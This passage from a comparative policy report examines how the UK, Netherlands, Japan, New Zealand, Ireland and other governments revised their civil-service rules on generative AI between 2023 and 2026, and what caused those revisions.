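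This suggests that the ban was partly a stopgap. Writing a one-sentence ban on ChatGPT is much quicker than setting up governance boards and conditions for different kinds of data. Once the department had written a detailed policy, it no longer needed the blanket ban. The new sentence refers to the AI policy by name, which is good evidence that the two are linked but not of why the department decided to write the policy. Given the order of events, the AI policy may also have allowed online tools for some weeks before the Acceptable Use Policy stopped forbidding them, in which case the May edit was only a correction.

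A spokesperson gave a reason in May 2025, telling Trendall's publication that AI could help the department respond faster and offer customers a more personal service. The spokesperson added that the department was "carefully accelerating its use" while restricting some capabilities for safety. This is evidence that the department wanted more AI use, but it does not show whether the wish came from ministers, senior officials or staff.

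There is less evidence for the other explanations. In 2024 the department was experimenting with an internal tool based on Microsoft Copilot, and officials may have learned from this that the risks were manageable. But a trial of an internal tool is weak evidence about ChatGPT, and the department did not mention any results when it lifted the ban.

The purchase of internal AI tools does not explain the change well, because the old policy already allowed approved internal tools. The US Department of Homeland Security withdrew access to public chatbots after building its own, whereas DWP opened up access to them. DWP may have concluded that one internal tool would not meet every need, but it has not said so.

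Hidden use at DWP is plausible because generative AI was already common across the British public sector, but there are no figures for the department itself. If thousands of its staff were using ChatGPT on their phones, allowing it on monitored devices would be safer. A careful security official might well have argued for that, though this is only a guess.

### Grading the causes

| Suggested cause | Netherlands | DWP |
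|---|---|---|
| Experience with the first rule | Stated, and it matches the provisions that changed | Timing only, from the Copilot experiment |
| Contracts and trusted tools | Stated as the reason for keeping the ban on consumer tools, but not for the looser rules | Timing only, and the change goes the wrong way |
| Staff already using public tools | Documented in 2023, but not given as a reason in 2025 | No evidence specific to the department |
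| Political pressure | Timing only for the new cabinet; the previous one had scheduled the review | Timing only for the new government; the wish for more AI use is stated |

Experience best explains the change in the Netherlands, where the government cited organisations' complaints and changed what they had complained about. A review date set in 2023 explains the timing reasonably well. According to the internal notes, officials also wanted wider adoption, so general enthusiasm for AI probably made them more willing to listen.

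The leading explanation for DWP's reversal is that the department wanted to speed up adoption, and the new AI policy made that easier. The evidence here is much thinner, consisting of one spokesperson's statement and the order of two documents. The government changed between the ban and the reversal, but no public record shows a minister asking for the reversal.

Dated comments from the Dutch review would help show whether experience or politics led to the change. If organisations were already complaining about the two assessments before the new cabinet took office in July 2024, that would be very strong evidence that the ministry learned from experience. If the complaints came only after the ministry announced that it wanted more room for innovation, officials may have been collecting support for a decision they had already made. Drafts from before July 2024 would show whether the ministry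 was already planning, under Van Huffelen, to drop the fixed assessments.

For DWP, the most useful document would be the paper asking a governance board to approve the AI security policy. A business case that cited results from the Copilot experiment would suggest that the department relaxed its ban because of what it had learned, while one that cited a request from ministers would suggest a political cause. The department's web filter should also have recorded how often staff tried to open ChatGPT during the ban. A large number of blocked attempts would not prove that hidden use caused the reversal unless the people who approved it had seen the figure.

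## Whether a new government changed the rules: the United Kingdom

No public record links the Department for Work and Pensions' reversal to the change of government, so the guidance for the whole civil service is a better place to look for a political cause. Officials published one edition about six months before Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and the next about seven months after. Much of the text is the same in both, so the differences are easy to find.

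The UK revisions are harder to explain. Labour ministers wanted the public sector to adopt AI quickly. If that changed the rules, staff should have gained permissions or lost safeguards after the election in ways the previous government had not already planned. If it changed only the presentation, the new edition should have a new foreword but much the same rules.

### From a short warning to a framework

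The UK government published its first guidance on 29 June 2023, for individual officials who might use ChatGPT or Google's Bard. They were first to consider three "Hows": how the system would use their question, how its answers could mislead, and how the tool worked. An official could, for example, ask how another country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, then check the facts against a citable source. Anyone who used a tool's output had to cite the tool in a footnote, with its web address.

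The replacement came out on 18 January 2024, less than three weeks after the promised six-month review was due. The UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) ("HMG" is His Majesty's Government) set out ten principles, mainly for people planning or building AI services. Teams could now use personal data in a service if they first assessed the risks under data protection law. The 2023 ban on personal data had applied to public tools, so this permission was an addition to the rules.

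These two texts, both issued under the Conservatives, differ more than the framework and its successor do. The review date explains the timing well. The new content was probably added because departments by then wanted to build their own services.

David Knott, the government's chief technology officer, called the framework "necessarily incomplete and dynamic" in its foreword and promised frequent updates, so a second edition was likely whoever won the election. However, the framework's publication page lists no changes before the government withdrew it in favour of the AI Playbook, which came out almost 13 months after the framework.

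### A new foreword

In January 2025 the Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, its programme for using AI to raise economic growth and improve public services. The playbook followed on 10 February. In its foreword, Feryal Clark, the minister for AI and digital government, presented it as part of the same effort, in which AI would help the public sector "deliver more with less". Knott, who had written the foreword in 2024, wrote a preface, placed after Clark's foreword.

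The launch was even more political. According to UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes AI Playbook for public services*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, urged specialists to use AI "at whiplash speed" and repair "our broken public services". In 2023 the government had asked civil servants to be "cautious and circumspect".

Knott's preface, by contrast, gives reasons for the revision that could apply under any government. Knott writes that the framework was incomplete and the technology had moved on, so officials expanded the text. Knott also cites the Conservatives' 2021 AI strategy and 2023 white paper, and the playbook's principles still build on the five in that white paper.

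The drafting process also makes it unlikely that the Action Plan shaped the rules much. The Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) credits more than 50 experts from the service and its parent department, as well as contributions from over 20 public bodies. A text that so many people had to read would have been mostly finished by January. The playbook also thanks a department under its pre-election name, but this is weak evidence of an early draft because officials could have copied the name from the framework's acknowledgements.

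### The ten principles compared

Both editions have ten principles in the same order. Five of the headings are identical. In the other five, officials replaced "generative AI" with "AI" and made small wording changes, such as changing "build and use" to "implement and use".

In the playbook's update log, the UK Government recorded that it had revised the principles to cover more than generative AI, added sections on topics such as user research and business cases, and expanded the material on ethics and collaboration. The log does not mention what officials removed, so finding those cuts requires comparing the two texts.

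| Provision | Framework, January 2024 | Playbook, February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Generative AI, mainly language models | All AI, including image and speech recognition | Added |
| Human validation | All decisions that the tool's output has fed into | High-risk decisions | Loosened |
| Choice of technology | Choose the most appropriate | Choose the most appropriate, and accept that AI is sometimes not the best solution | Tightened slightly |
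| Public records of algorithmic tools | Public bodies "should" use the government's standard form | Central departments and some other bodies must use it | Tightened |
| Review board | One possible way to review projects | Recommended | Tightened |
| Uses to avoid | Six | Two | Shortened |
| Environmental impact | A section of its own, with advice to pick the smallest suitable model | Part of a section on societal wellbeing, without that advice | Partly dropped |
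| Advice on building systems | In the main text | In separate articles and courses | Moved |

The change to human validation looks like what a government in a hurry would want. The framework required an appropriately trained person to review a tool's outputs and someone to validate every decision those outputs had influenced. The playbook requires human validation only for high-risk decisions.

The playbook's wider scope explains at least part of this. It covers airport gates that use facial recognition to check passports, which would be pointless if an officer had to confirm each decision. The drafters could have kept the stricter rule for generative AI alone, but did not. Little changed for people using a chatbot at a desk, who must still check that any output they use is accurate and does not discriminate.

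The list of uses to avoid shrank for a similar reason. In 2024 officials advised against generative AI for fully automated decisions, high-risk applications, tasks that need an almost instant response, tasks that need high accuracy, decisions in which every step must be explained, and subjects with little training data. Only the first two remain on the list. Most of the others appear elsewhere in the playbook. Teams should still avoid less explainable methods where an explanation is essential, and the warnings about accuracy and limited training data are now in the discussion of AI's limitations. The warning about slow responses, which was true of many language models but not of AI in general, seems to have been dropped.

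Officials did soften one of the two remaining rules. The framework ruled out leaving significant decisions, such as those about someone's health, to generative AI alone. The playbook's list asks teams to "be cautious" about them. A later passage is firmer and requires a human decision-maker wherever a service affects a person's legal status or rights.

#### Transparency records

The largest tightening concerns the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a standard form on which public bodies publicly describe their algorithmic tools. A department that uses AI to help rank grant applications, for instance, would have to document the tool and publish the record. An assistant that only tidies up emails would probably not need a record, because the requirement covers tools used in making decisions.

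The new government deserves little credit for this. The Conservatives had announced in February 2024, weeks after publishing the framework, that departments would have to use the standard. Labour kept that decision, and the playbook brought the guidance into line with it.

#### The environment

Environmental advice lost the most detail. The framework's environmental section mentioned the water used to cool data centres and the mining of rare metals for computer chips. Teams were to choose the smallest model that met their needs, estimate the system's lifetime carbon footprint, and be open about its environmental impact.

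In the playbook, officials reduced this to a paragraph on sustainability and two recommendations. Teams should assess the impact before they start, consider whether a less energy-intensive system could do the job, and look at suppliers' use of renewable energy. The advice about the smallest model is missing, although "less energy-intensive" partly covers it. Because generative AI is expensive to run, the playbook still advises staff, in almost the same words, not to use it for tasks that other available technology could do.

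The change to a Labour government is much easier to see in the playbook's foreword than in its principles. The playbook is looser than the framework in some places and stricter in others. A few of the looser provisions suit a government that wants more AI, but the playbook's wider scope would explain most of them whichever party was in power.

The rule on public tools also remained after the change of party. In the playbook, the UK Government bars staff from entering official information into them unless it has been published or cleared for publication. This is at least as strict as the 2023 rule, even though ministers were asking for very fast progress.

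### Which guidance was in force

In May 2025 the government opened the AI Knowledge Hub, a website with case studies, a library of prompts and short how-to pages. Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told the House of Lords in a written answer on 20 March 2026 that the hub "supersedes the AI Playbook" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She added that more than 221,000 civil servants had taken part in the AI for All training programme between October 2025 and February 2026.

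The officials responsible for the playbook, however, seem to have thought it had not been replaced. In its published plans from early 2026, the Government Digital Service described the hub as bringing together guidance "like the AI Playbook", and it planned to update the playbook's section on buying AI that April. The UK Government's separate guidance on AI coding assistants also applies the playbook's ten principles one by one.

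The government's web pages did not make clear whether the playbook was still current. The government had marked the 2023 guidance as superseded and the framework as withdrawn, but the playbook's page had no such notice as of February 2026 (UK Government, 2025). In June, three months after the Lords answer, the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector* still offered the playbook as the guidance to use. Officials had last edited that page a year earlier, so they may have neglected to update it.

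This matters more to a team planning a service than to an official with a simple question. Under both sources, the official should check a chatbot's answer. The team needs to know whether principles on review boards and human validation still apply to it, and the two statements from 2026 suggest different answers.

The move to a website also made the guidance easier to revise. The playbook is a single document, and changing its principles means going back to many of the departments that contributed. A small team can write, publish and alter the hub's short pages in a few days. This helps keep advice current, but it also makes it easier for a minister to have a particular page rewritten.

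### The page about thanking chatbots

In late September 2026 the press reported on one of those pages, the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*. Half of it covers using AI responsibly. The other half, on using it sustainably, began from the premise that AI uses more energy than standard tools. Staff were to consider whether a spreadsheet or a search engine would do instead, and to use AI only when they needed it. If they could choose a model, they were to pick the smallest that would work, such as Gemini Flash instead of Gemini Pro, or GPT Instant instead of GPT Thinking. They were to write few prompts and keep them short, and they didn't need to say thank you.

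The remark about thanks made headlines, including *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots* on the technology site Tom's Hardware on 28 September (Haslam, 2026). By 1 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had ordered a new version of the guidance, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026). Narayan agreed that the environment and running costs were important but said "so is encouraging AI adoption", and that officials were reviewing similar pages.

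Koopman reports that the new version emphasises responsible use, where the old one discouraged unnecessary use. But both versions require staff to check output for errors, bias and unfairness, protect sensitive information, use the systems their department provides, and rely on their own judgement. Both also include the sentence "You are responsible for any content or decisions you make using AI". Since Narayan still called energy and cost important, the new version may keep some milder advice on them.

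The rewrite didn't change anyone's permissions. The September page was advice, labelled as a draft and a starting point, and it told readers to follow their own department's policies. Someone could use a large model to sort 200 published grant titles by theme both before and after the rewrite, but the earlier page would have discouraged it by suggesting a spreadsheet first. The applicants' personal details were off limits throughout.

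There is a reasonable case for each version. A civil servant who spends a minute deciding whether a question needs a larger model may well cost the taxpayer more than the model would. Smaller models also tend to make more mistakes, which users then have to catch. But small costs add up across hundreds of thousands of staff, especially where a supplier charges by usage. The US Interior Department similarly advises its staff to write efficient prompts to control spending, without discouraging them from using AI.

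#### Where the advice came from

The cause of the rewrite is unusually well documented, because the minister gave the order and the reason in public. Press coverage probably prompted the order, since Narayan might otherwise never have seen one draft page among many on a website. Embarrassing stories usually lead officials to tighten rules, but this one was about excessive caution, so it led a minister to loosen advice.

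Party politics explains very little of the 2026 change to the page. Labour had been in office for more than two years, and the officials who wrote the page and the minister who objected to it worked for the same government. The advice also dated from before Labour took office. The Conservatives' framework had told teams to choose the smallest suitable model and not to use generative AI where other tools would do. Labour's playbook, which had a foreword by a Labour minister, dropped the first point and kept the second. In 2026 officials restored the first point, with named products as examples, and a different Labour minister had the page changed.

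Narayan's review of similar pages could have a larger effect than the rewrite. Under the playbook's second principle, staff should use AI "only when relevant, appropriate and proportionate", a more formal way of saying only when needed. If the review leads to a change in that sentence, a minister will have changed one of the ten principles. If it covers only the hub, the government will be encouraging more use on one website and restraint in a document that it may or may not have replaced.

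### Agreements with AI companies

The government also made agreements with AI companies that could in principle have influenced the guidance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. These memoranda are statements of intent, not purchases.

The dates rule out a simple connection between the memoranda and the playbook. The Anthropic memorandum came four days after the playbook, and the OpenAI one more than five months after. Talks with Anthropic probably overlapped with the last stage of drafting, but the playbook's principles had mostly been in place since January 2024. The government thanks Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft for contributing to the playbook, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The same four companies had contributed to the framework, along with the consultancy BCG.

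The documents do show a longer-standing relationship with suppliers. Both editions describe, in nearly the same words, memoranda that the government's purchasing agency had signed to get discounts on software and cloud services. The Government Digital Service said it had produced the civil service's new AI courses with several leading technology firms. Companies therefore had a part in the guidance, beginning before the election, and in the training that went with it.

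The knowledge hub opened between the two memoranda, but that is weak evidence of supplier influence, even for evidence based only on timing. The September 2026 page shows no sign of supplier influence either. Its advice was to favour Google's and OpenAI's smaller models and send fewer prompts, which a company that charges by usage would not have requested. Suppliers may have been pleased when the advice changed, but the reason Narayan gave was the government's ambition to expand AI use, which the new government had been expressing since at least January 2025.

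### Party, minister and routine

Most changes to the UK's written rules were routine revisions. Officials set a six-month review in 2023 and kept to it, promised further updates in 2024, and then produced a second edition as promised. The routine updates continued in January 2026, when officials refreshed the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, which covers any public sector project that uses data, AI or automated decisions, and planned an interactive version for that spring.

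The change of party probably had some effect on when the playbook appeared and certainly affected how ministers presented it. The framework had gone a year without an update, and the technology secretary launched the new edition within weeks of the Action Plan. A new government that wanted to show progress on AI had a good reason to finish a slow document. But no provision in the playbook clearly required a Labour government, and the most significant tightening began under the Conservatives.

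Some of the political effect may not show up in a comparison of published versions. An official who drafts the next page for the hub will remember what happened to the last one, and may leave out a sentence about energy or cost before any minister sees it, which no version history would record. Drafters could also have trimmed the environmental section in 2024 because they guessed what new ministers would like. The playbook's additions on transparency and review boards suggest that drafters weren't only removing material they thought ministers would dislike, though these additions were less likely to annoy anyone.

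Narayan's intervention is the clearest case of a politician changing British guidance, and it affected one advisory page. In the United States, a new president ordered a rewrite of binding guidance, and the new version dropped several protections for the public.

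## Which provisions moved across countries

The British and Australian revisions each loosened some provisions and tightened others. In Australia, staff gained freedom while their agencies took on new duties. If this pattern is general, it should also appear in Japan, New Zealand and Ireland, which all revised their guidance between 2023 and 2025.

### Japan

Japan's ministries agreed on common rules for ChatGPT and similar services on 8 May 2023 and revised them on 15 September. The Cabinet Office's draft of the revised agreement, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ* (2023), bars confidential information from any service offered on standard terms, because a ministry usually cannot negotiate special security or data handling with the supplier. The government attributed the revision to discussions in its AI Strategy Council and AI Strategy Team, but this doesn't explain what was wrong with the May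 text.

The next edition, 2.1, came out on 25 March 2025. According to the Digital Agency's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ* (2025), ministries now had to send their reports to a different body because the government had set up a new coordinating council in December 2024. The change hardly mattered to staff.

The next text, the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Governments' Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025), went much further, and the stated reason for it was new technology. According to the OECD, each ministry appointed a chief AI officer, who decides which projects are high-risk and reports them to an advisory board.

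The OECD also records that all 25 national ministries had begun using generative AI by September 2025. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* gives a lower figure, about 90% of government agencies, possibly because the underlying survey also counted other bodies. Agencies had reported no risk incidents, so the stricter oversight in the 2026 version was probably not a response to an incident inside the government.

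### New Zealand

New Zealand released interim guidance on 26 July 2023, according to the law firm Lane Neave's *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*. The New Zealand government's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023) advised agencies to keep personal information out of external tools and data classified SENSITIVE or above out of all tools. Any test or use needed a privacy impact assessment with senior approval. Agencies were to block the tools until they had applied the guidance, but the advice did not suggest a ban and encouraged cautious trials.

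FBTech's *Public Service Safely Adopting AI* (2025) reported that by early February 2025 New Zealand had a framework for all AI in the public service, with separate guidance on generative AI beneath it. The guidance loosened most clearly on what agencies may use generative AI for. In 2023 officials advised against using it in public-facing channels, and against entering anything that an agency would withhold under the Official Information Act, the country's freedom of information law. In 2025 the government listed chatbots for the public, and help with requests under that act, among the opportunities. It also distinguished public AI from "enterprise" systems that an agency controls, so an agency could process such requests in its own system without relaxing its rule for public tools.

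The government said it revised the guidance in response to feedback from agencies, which plausibly had plenty to report. By July 2024, 37 of 50 government organisations were using AI, in 108 different ways, according to HRD's *New Zealand unveils safe AI use guidelines for public sector*. Only the timing suggests a political cause. A National-led government had replaced Labour in November 2023, and its minister, Judith Collins, presented the new guidance as a way to raise productivity. But officials had called the 2023 text interim from the start and promised to review it, without setting a date.

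### Ireland

In spring 2023, some Irish departments allowed ChatGPT while others blocked or restricted it, according to ministers' answers to parliamentary questions reported by RTÉ, the national broadcaster. Departments asked the National Cyber Security Centre for advice, and it replied on 1 June. Its *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023) recommended restricting access to generative AI tools by default, with exceptions for an approved business case. Staff were not to use public versions for business, enter any government information, or rely on generative AI to draft policy. One department had blocked AI tools on this advice and was using no chatbots that October, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2023).

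The Irish government approved interim guidelines on 9 January 2024. *Government commits to using trustworthy AI in the Public Service* (2024) linked them to the recent agreement on the EU's AI Act. That agreement explains the timing of the guidelines better than their content, because a working group was already drafting principles in October 2023, according to a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2023). *Interim Guidelines for Use of AI in the Public Service* (2024) adopted seven requirements written by an EU expert group, including transparency and accountability. It suggested using AI for first drafts of letters, press releases and briefs, but always required a person to review the result.

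According to the OECD, the government had scheduled fuller guidelines for 2025. It published them on 8 May, so planned review is the best-supported trigger. The minister, Jack Chambers, also wanted public servants to use AI more broadly, according to Law Society Gazette's *State use of AI to retain human oversight*. The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025) reported that staff could now use AI to draft reports, and listed policy analysis among the tasks AI could support.

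Access to public chatbots did not become easier. Ireland's guidelines advised against free tools, RTÉ reported in *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service*. Sanchez-Graells's *GenAI in the public sector* quotes a passage in which officials repeated the 2023 recommendation to restrict access by default.

Public bodies were still following the 2023 advice that month. The National Transport Authority prohibited generative AI "by default" and the Agri-Food Regulator did not permit it, according to The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025), which drew on responses from 58 organisations. The NCSC has since marked its 2023 document as deprecated. Its *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) urged public bodies to ask how to adopt AI securely instead of whether to adopt it.

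### Ten provisions in eight countries

The table shows how ten kinds of provision changed in each country. For the United States, the marks compare OMB's memoranda of 2024 and 2025, except in the first two rows, where each agency decides. For the other countries, they compare the first text of 2023 with the rules in force at the end of 2025. The first two Japanese marks cover only the agreement among ministries, up to March 2025. A dash means there is too little to compare.

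| Provision | US | UK | Australia | Canada | Netherlands | Japan | New Zealand | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to public tools | Varies | Unchanged | Loosened | Loosened | Tightened | Unchanged | – | Unchanged |
| Data allowed in public tools | Varies | Unchanged | Loosened | Unchanged | – | Unchanged | – | Unchanged |
| Checking outputs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Tightened | Unchanged | – | – | Unchanged | Unchanged |
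| Telling people AI was used | Dropped | Tightened | Added | Unchanged | – | – | Unchanged | Added |
| Banned or discouraged uses | – | Loosened | Loosened | – | – | – | Loosened | Loosened |
| Impact assessment or prior approval | Loosened | Added | Added | Tightened | Loosened | Added | – | Tightened |
| Rights of affected people | Dropped | Unchanged | Added | – | – | – | – | Added |
| Conditions on suppliers | Tightened | – | Added | Added | Added | – | – | Added |
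| Training | Unchanged | Added | Tightened | Added | – | – | Added | Unchanged |
| Named responsible officials | Unchanged | – | Added | – | Loosened | Added | – | Added |

Some marks simplify a mixed record. OMB dropped the notice requirement and the right to opt out but kept a form of appeal. Australia loosened its rule on routine information but tightened its rule on copyright material. The British mark for checking outputs refers to staff using AI in their everyday work, because the playbook relaxed the rule on validating decisions.

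### Where the changes agree

Five governments made their conditions on suppliers stricter, and none relaxed them. The United States required an agency's explicit consent before a supplier could train commercial models on non-public data, Ireland made suppliers confirm that their data complied with data protection law, and Australia and Canada acted against DeepSeek. Such conditions fall mostly on companies, so a government that wants its staff to use more AI can adopt them without slowing them down.

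Training requirements also only grew in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. But the lists of banned or discouraged uses became looser in all four countries where a comparison is possible. The 2023 guidance ruled out whole kinds of task, such as writing code for government systems in Australia or serving the public in New Zealand. Later versions allowed these tasks under certain conditions.

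The duty to check outputs barely changed, as most countries included it in their first rules and kept it. Only Australia relaxed its limits on putting data into public tools. Most of the new permissions to use sensitive material applied to approved tools. Like the US Interior Department, Australia's Finance Department later separated approved from public use within a single product. It kept personal and sensitive information out of Copilot's web mode, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*.

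Only the United States removed protections for people affected by AI, notably the right to be told when it contributed to a decision against them. In the same period, Australia required agencies to give the public a way to report safety concerns, and Ireland adopted a requirement for accessible redress. Both requirements are less specific than the right the United States removed.

### Looser access, tighter accountability?

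The first two rows and the row on banned uses cover what staff may do. In these rows, countries loosened provisions in seven cases and tightened them in one, when the Netherlands extended its ban on consumer tools. In the other seven rows, which cover safeguards and accountability, countries tightened or added provisions in 23 cases and loosened or dropped them in five, all in the United States or the Netherlands.

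The common description, looser on access and tighter on accountability, therefore fits Australia and Canada well. It fits Britain, New Zealand and Ireland only if "access" means the range of permitted tasks, since none of the three clearly widened access to public chatbots. For Japan, only the part about accountability fits. The United States goes against the pattern on accountability to the public, though it kept its chief AI officers and public inventories.

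The Dutch exception is milder, since the ministry only made its fixed procedures more flexible and nobody outside government lost a right.

The count of stricter marks is also inflated, because 17 of the 23 are additions, meaning duties on subjects the first rules did not cover. Those rules were often short and narrow. Ireland's first text, for example, came from a cyber security agency that left ethics and transparency to another department, so almost anything the government later wrote on those subjects counts as new. Without the additions, the accountability rows contain six tightenings and five loosenings or deletions, so governments revising a safeguard they already had were about as likely to weaken it as to strengthen it.

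The new duties mostly make officials answerable to other officials. A Japanese chief AI officer reports to an advisory board, and an Australian agency keeps an internal register. These arrangements may well protect the public, but citizens can't use them to challenge a decision.

### Published comparisons

Think Digital identified 12 central themes in the guidelines it reviewed in 2024, including data security, accuracy, training and disclosure. It listed four others as still emerging: AI-written code, test environments, work with Indigenous communities, and environmental impact. Between 2023 and 2025, rules on data in public tools and on checking outputs barely changed, but several governments changed their rules on training and disclosure. Australia also loosened its rule on AI-written code, and Britain cut its environmental advice.

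*Navigating Governance Paradigms* (Luna, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found much less agreement. It divided the governance of generative AI in six jurisdictions, including the EU, China and Singapore, into 15 processes, and all the approaches aligned on only one. Its sources were mostly laws, bills and frameworks for developers and providers, which explains much of the difference. Governments disagree about how far to regulate companies, but they face much the same problem when an official pastes a personnel file into a free chatbot.

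Both studies describe a single moment, so they can show agreement but not movement. Nor did either examine whether anyone followed the rules.

### Whether staff knew the rules

In March 2025, Esnaashari and colleagues asked 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries whether they knew of particular AI guidelines. Only 8% of the British respondents had heard of the Generative AI Framework, which the government had published 14 months earlier. In Britain, 65% of respondents were concerned about a lack of guidance, as were 55% in the United States. The researchers conclude that policies failing to reach workers are a bigger problem than missing policies.

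That conclusion is plausible, but the 8% is weak evidence for it. Officials wrote the framework for central government, where only 21% of the British respondents worked, while more than half worked in education or health. The government had also replaced the framework with the AI Playbook a month before the survey. Among American respondents, 9% said they knew the British framework, slightly more than among the British. This suggests some people ticked names that merely sounded familiar, and the researchers warn that respondents may have overstated their awareness.

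The survey's figures on use bear more directly on the rules:

| Respondents in | Use or have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55% | 36% |
| US | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 65% | 19% |

Some respondents may not know what their employer has adopted, but the gap still suggests, as the researchers infer, that many use consumer tools under consumer terms. If so, much of the actual use falls under the provisions that governments revised least, which cover access to public tools and the data that staff may enter.

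Supervisors were more aware of the guidelines than other staff. The researchers therefore recommend spreading guidance through supervisors and induction, and attaching it to the tools. For example, people who have never opened the guidance would still see the warning screens that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggested in October 2025.

The survey covers only three of the eight countries in the table, and about 70 of its respondents worked in Ireland. It took place before the American, Dutch, Japanese and Irish revisions of April and May 2025 and the Australian revision of October 2025, so it cannot show whether any of them reached staff.

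### The limits of eight countries

All eight countries are rich democracies and members of the OECD, and six of them govern mainly in English. They are also the countries whose successive texts are easiest to find and compare. A government that never wrote rules, kept them secret or never revised its 2023 text would not appear in a study of revisions.

The eight governments are not independent cases either. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence and publish joint security advice. Ireland and the Netherlands wrote their guidance under the same data protection law and with the same AI Act in mind. New Zealand's officials listed a British cyber security article as further reading in 2023, and the country's cabinet later adopted the OECD's AI principles. When two of these governments make the same change, one may have borrowed it from the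 other, or both may have taken it from a common source.

Agreement is also less impressive with so few governments. If each of the five governments that changed their conditions on suppliers had been equally likely to loosen or tighten them, all five would still have moved in the same direction one time in 16. For a row with four changes, the figure is one in eight, and in a table with ten rows, agreement of that size could easily appear by chance.

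Nearly half of the South African respondents had heard of their country's national AI policy framework, and 84% had used generative AI at work. No rich English-speaking country in the survey came close on either measure. The South African respondents were younger than the other groups and more likely to work in technology, which explains part of the difference. In a table that included South Africa, India or Brazil, quite different rows might have moved together.
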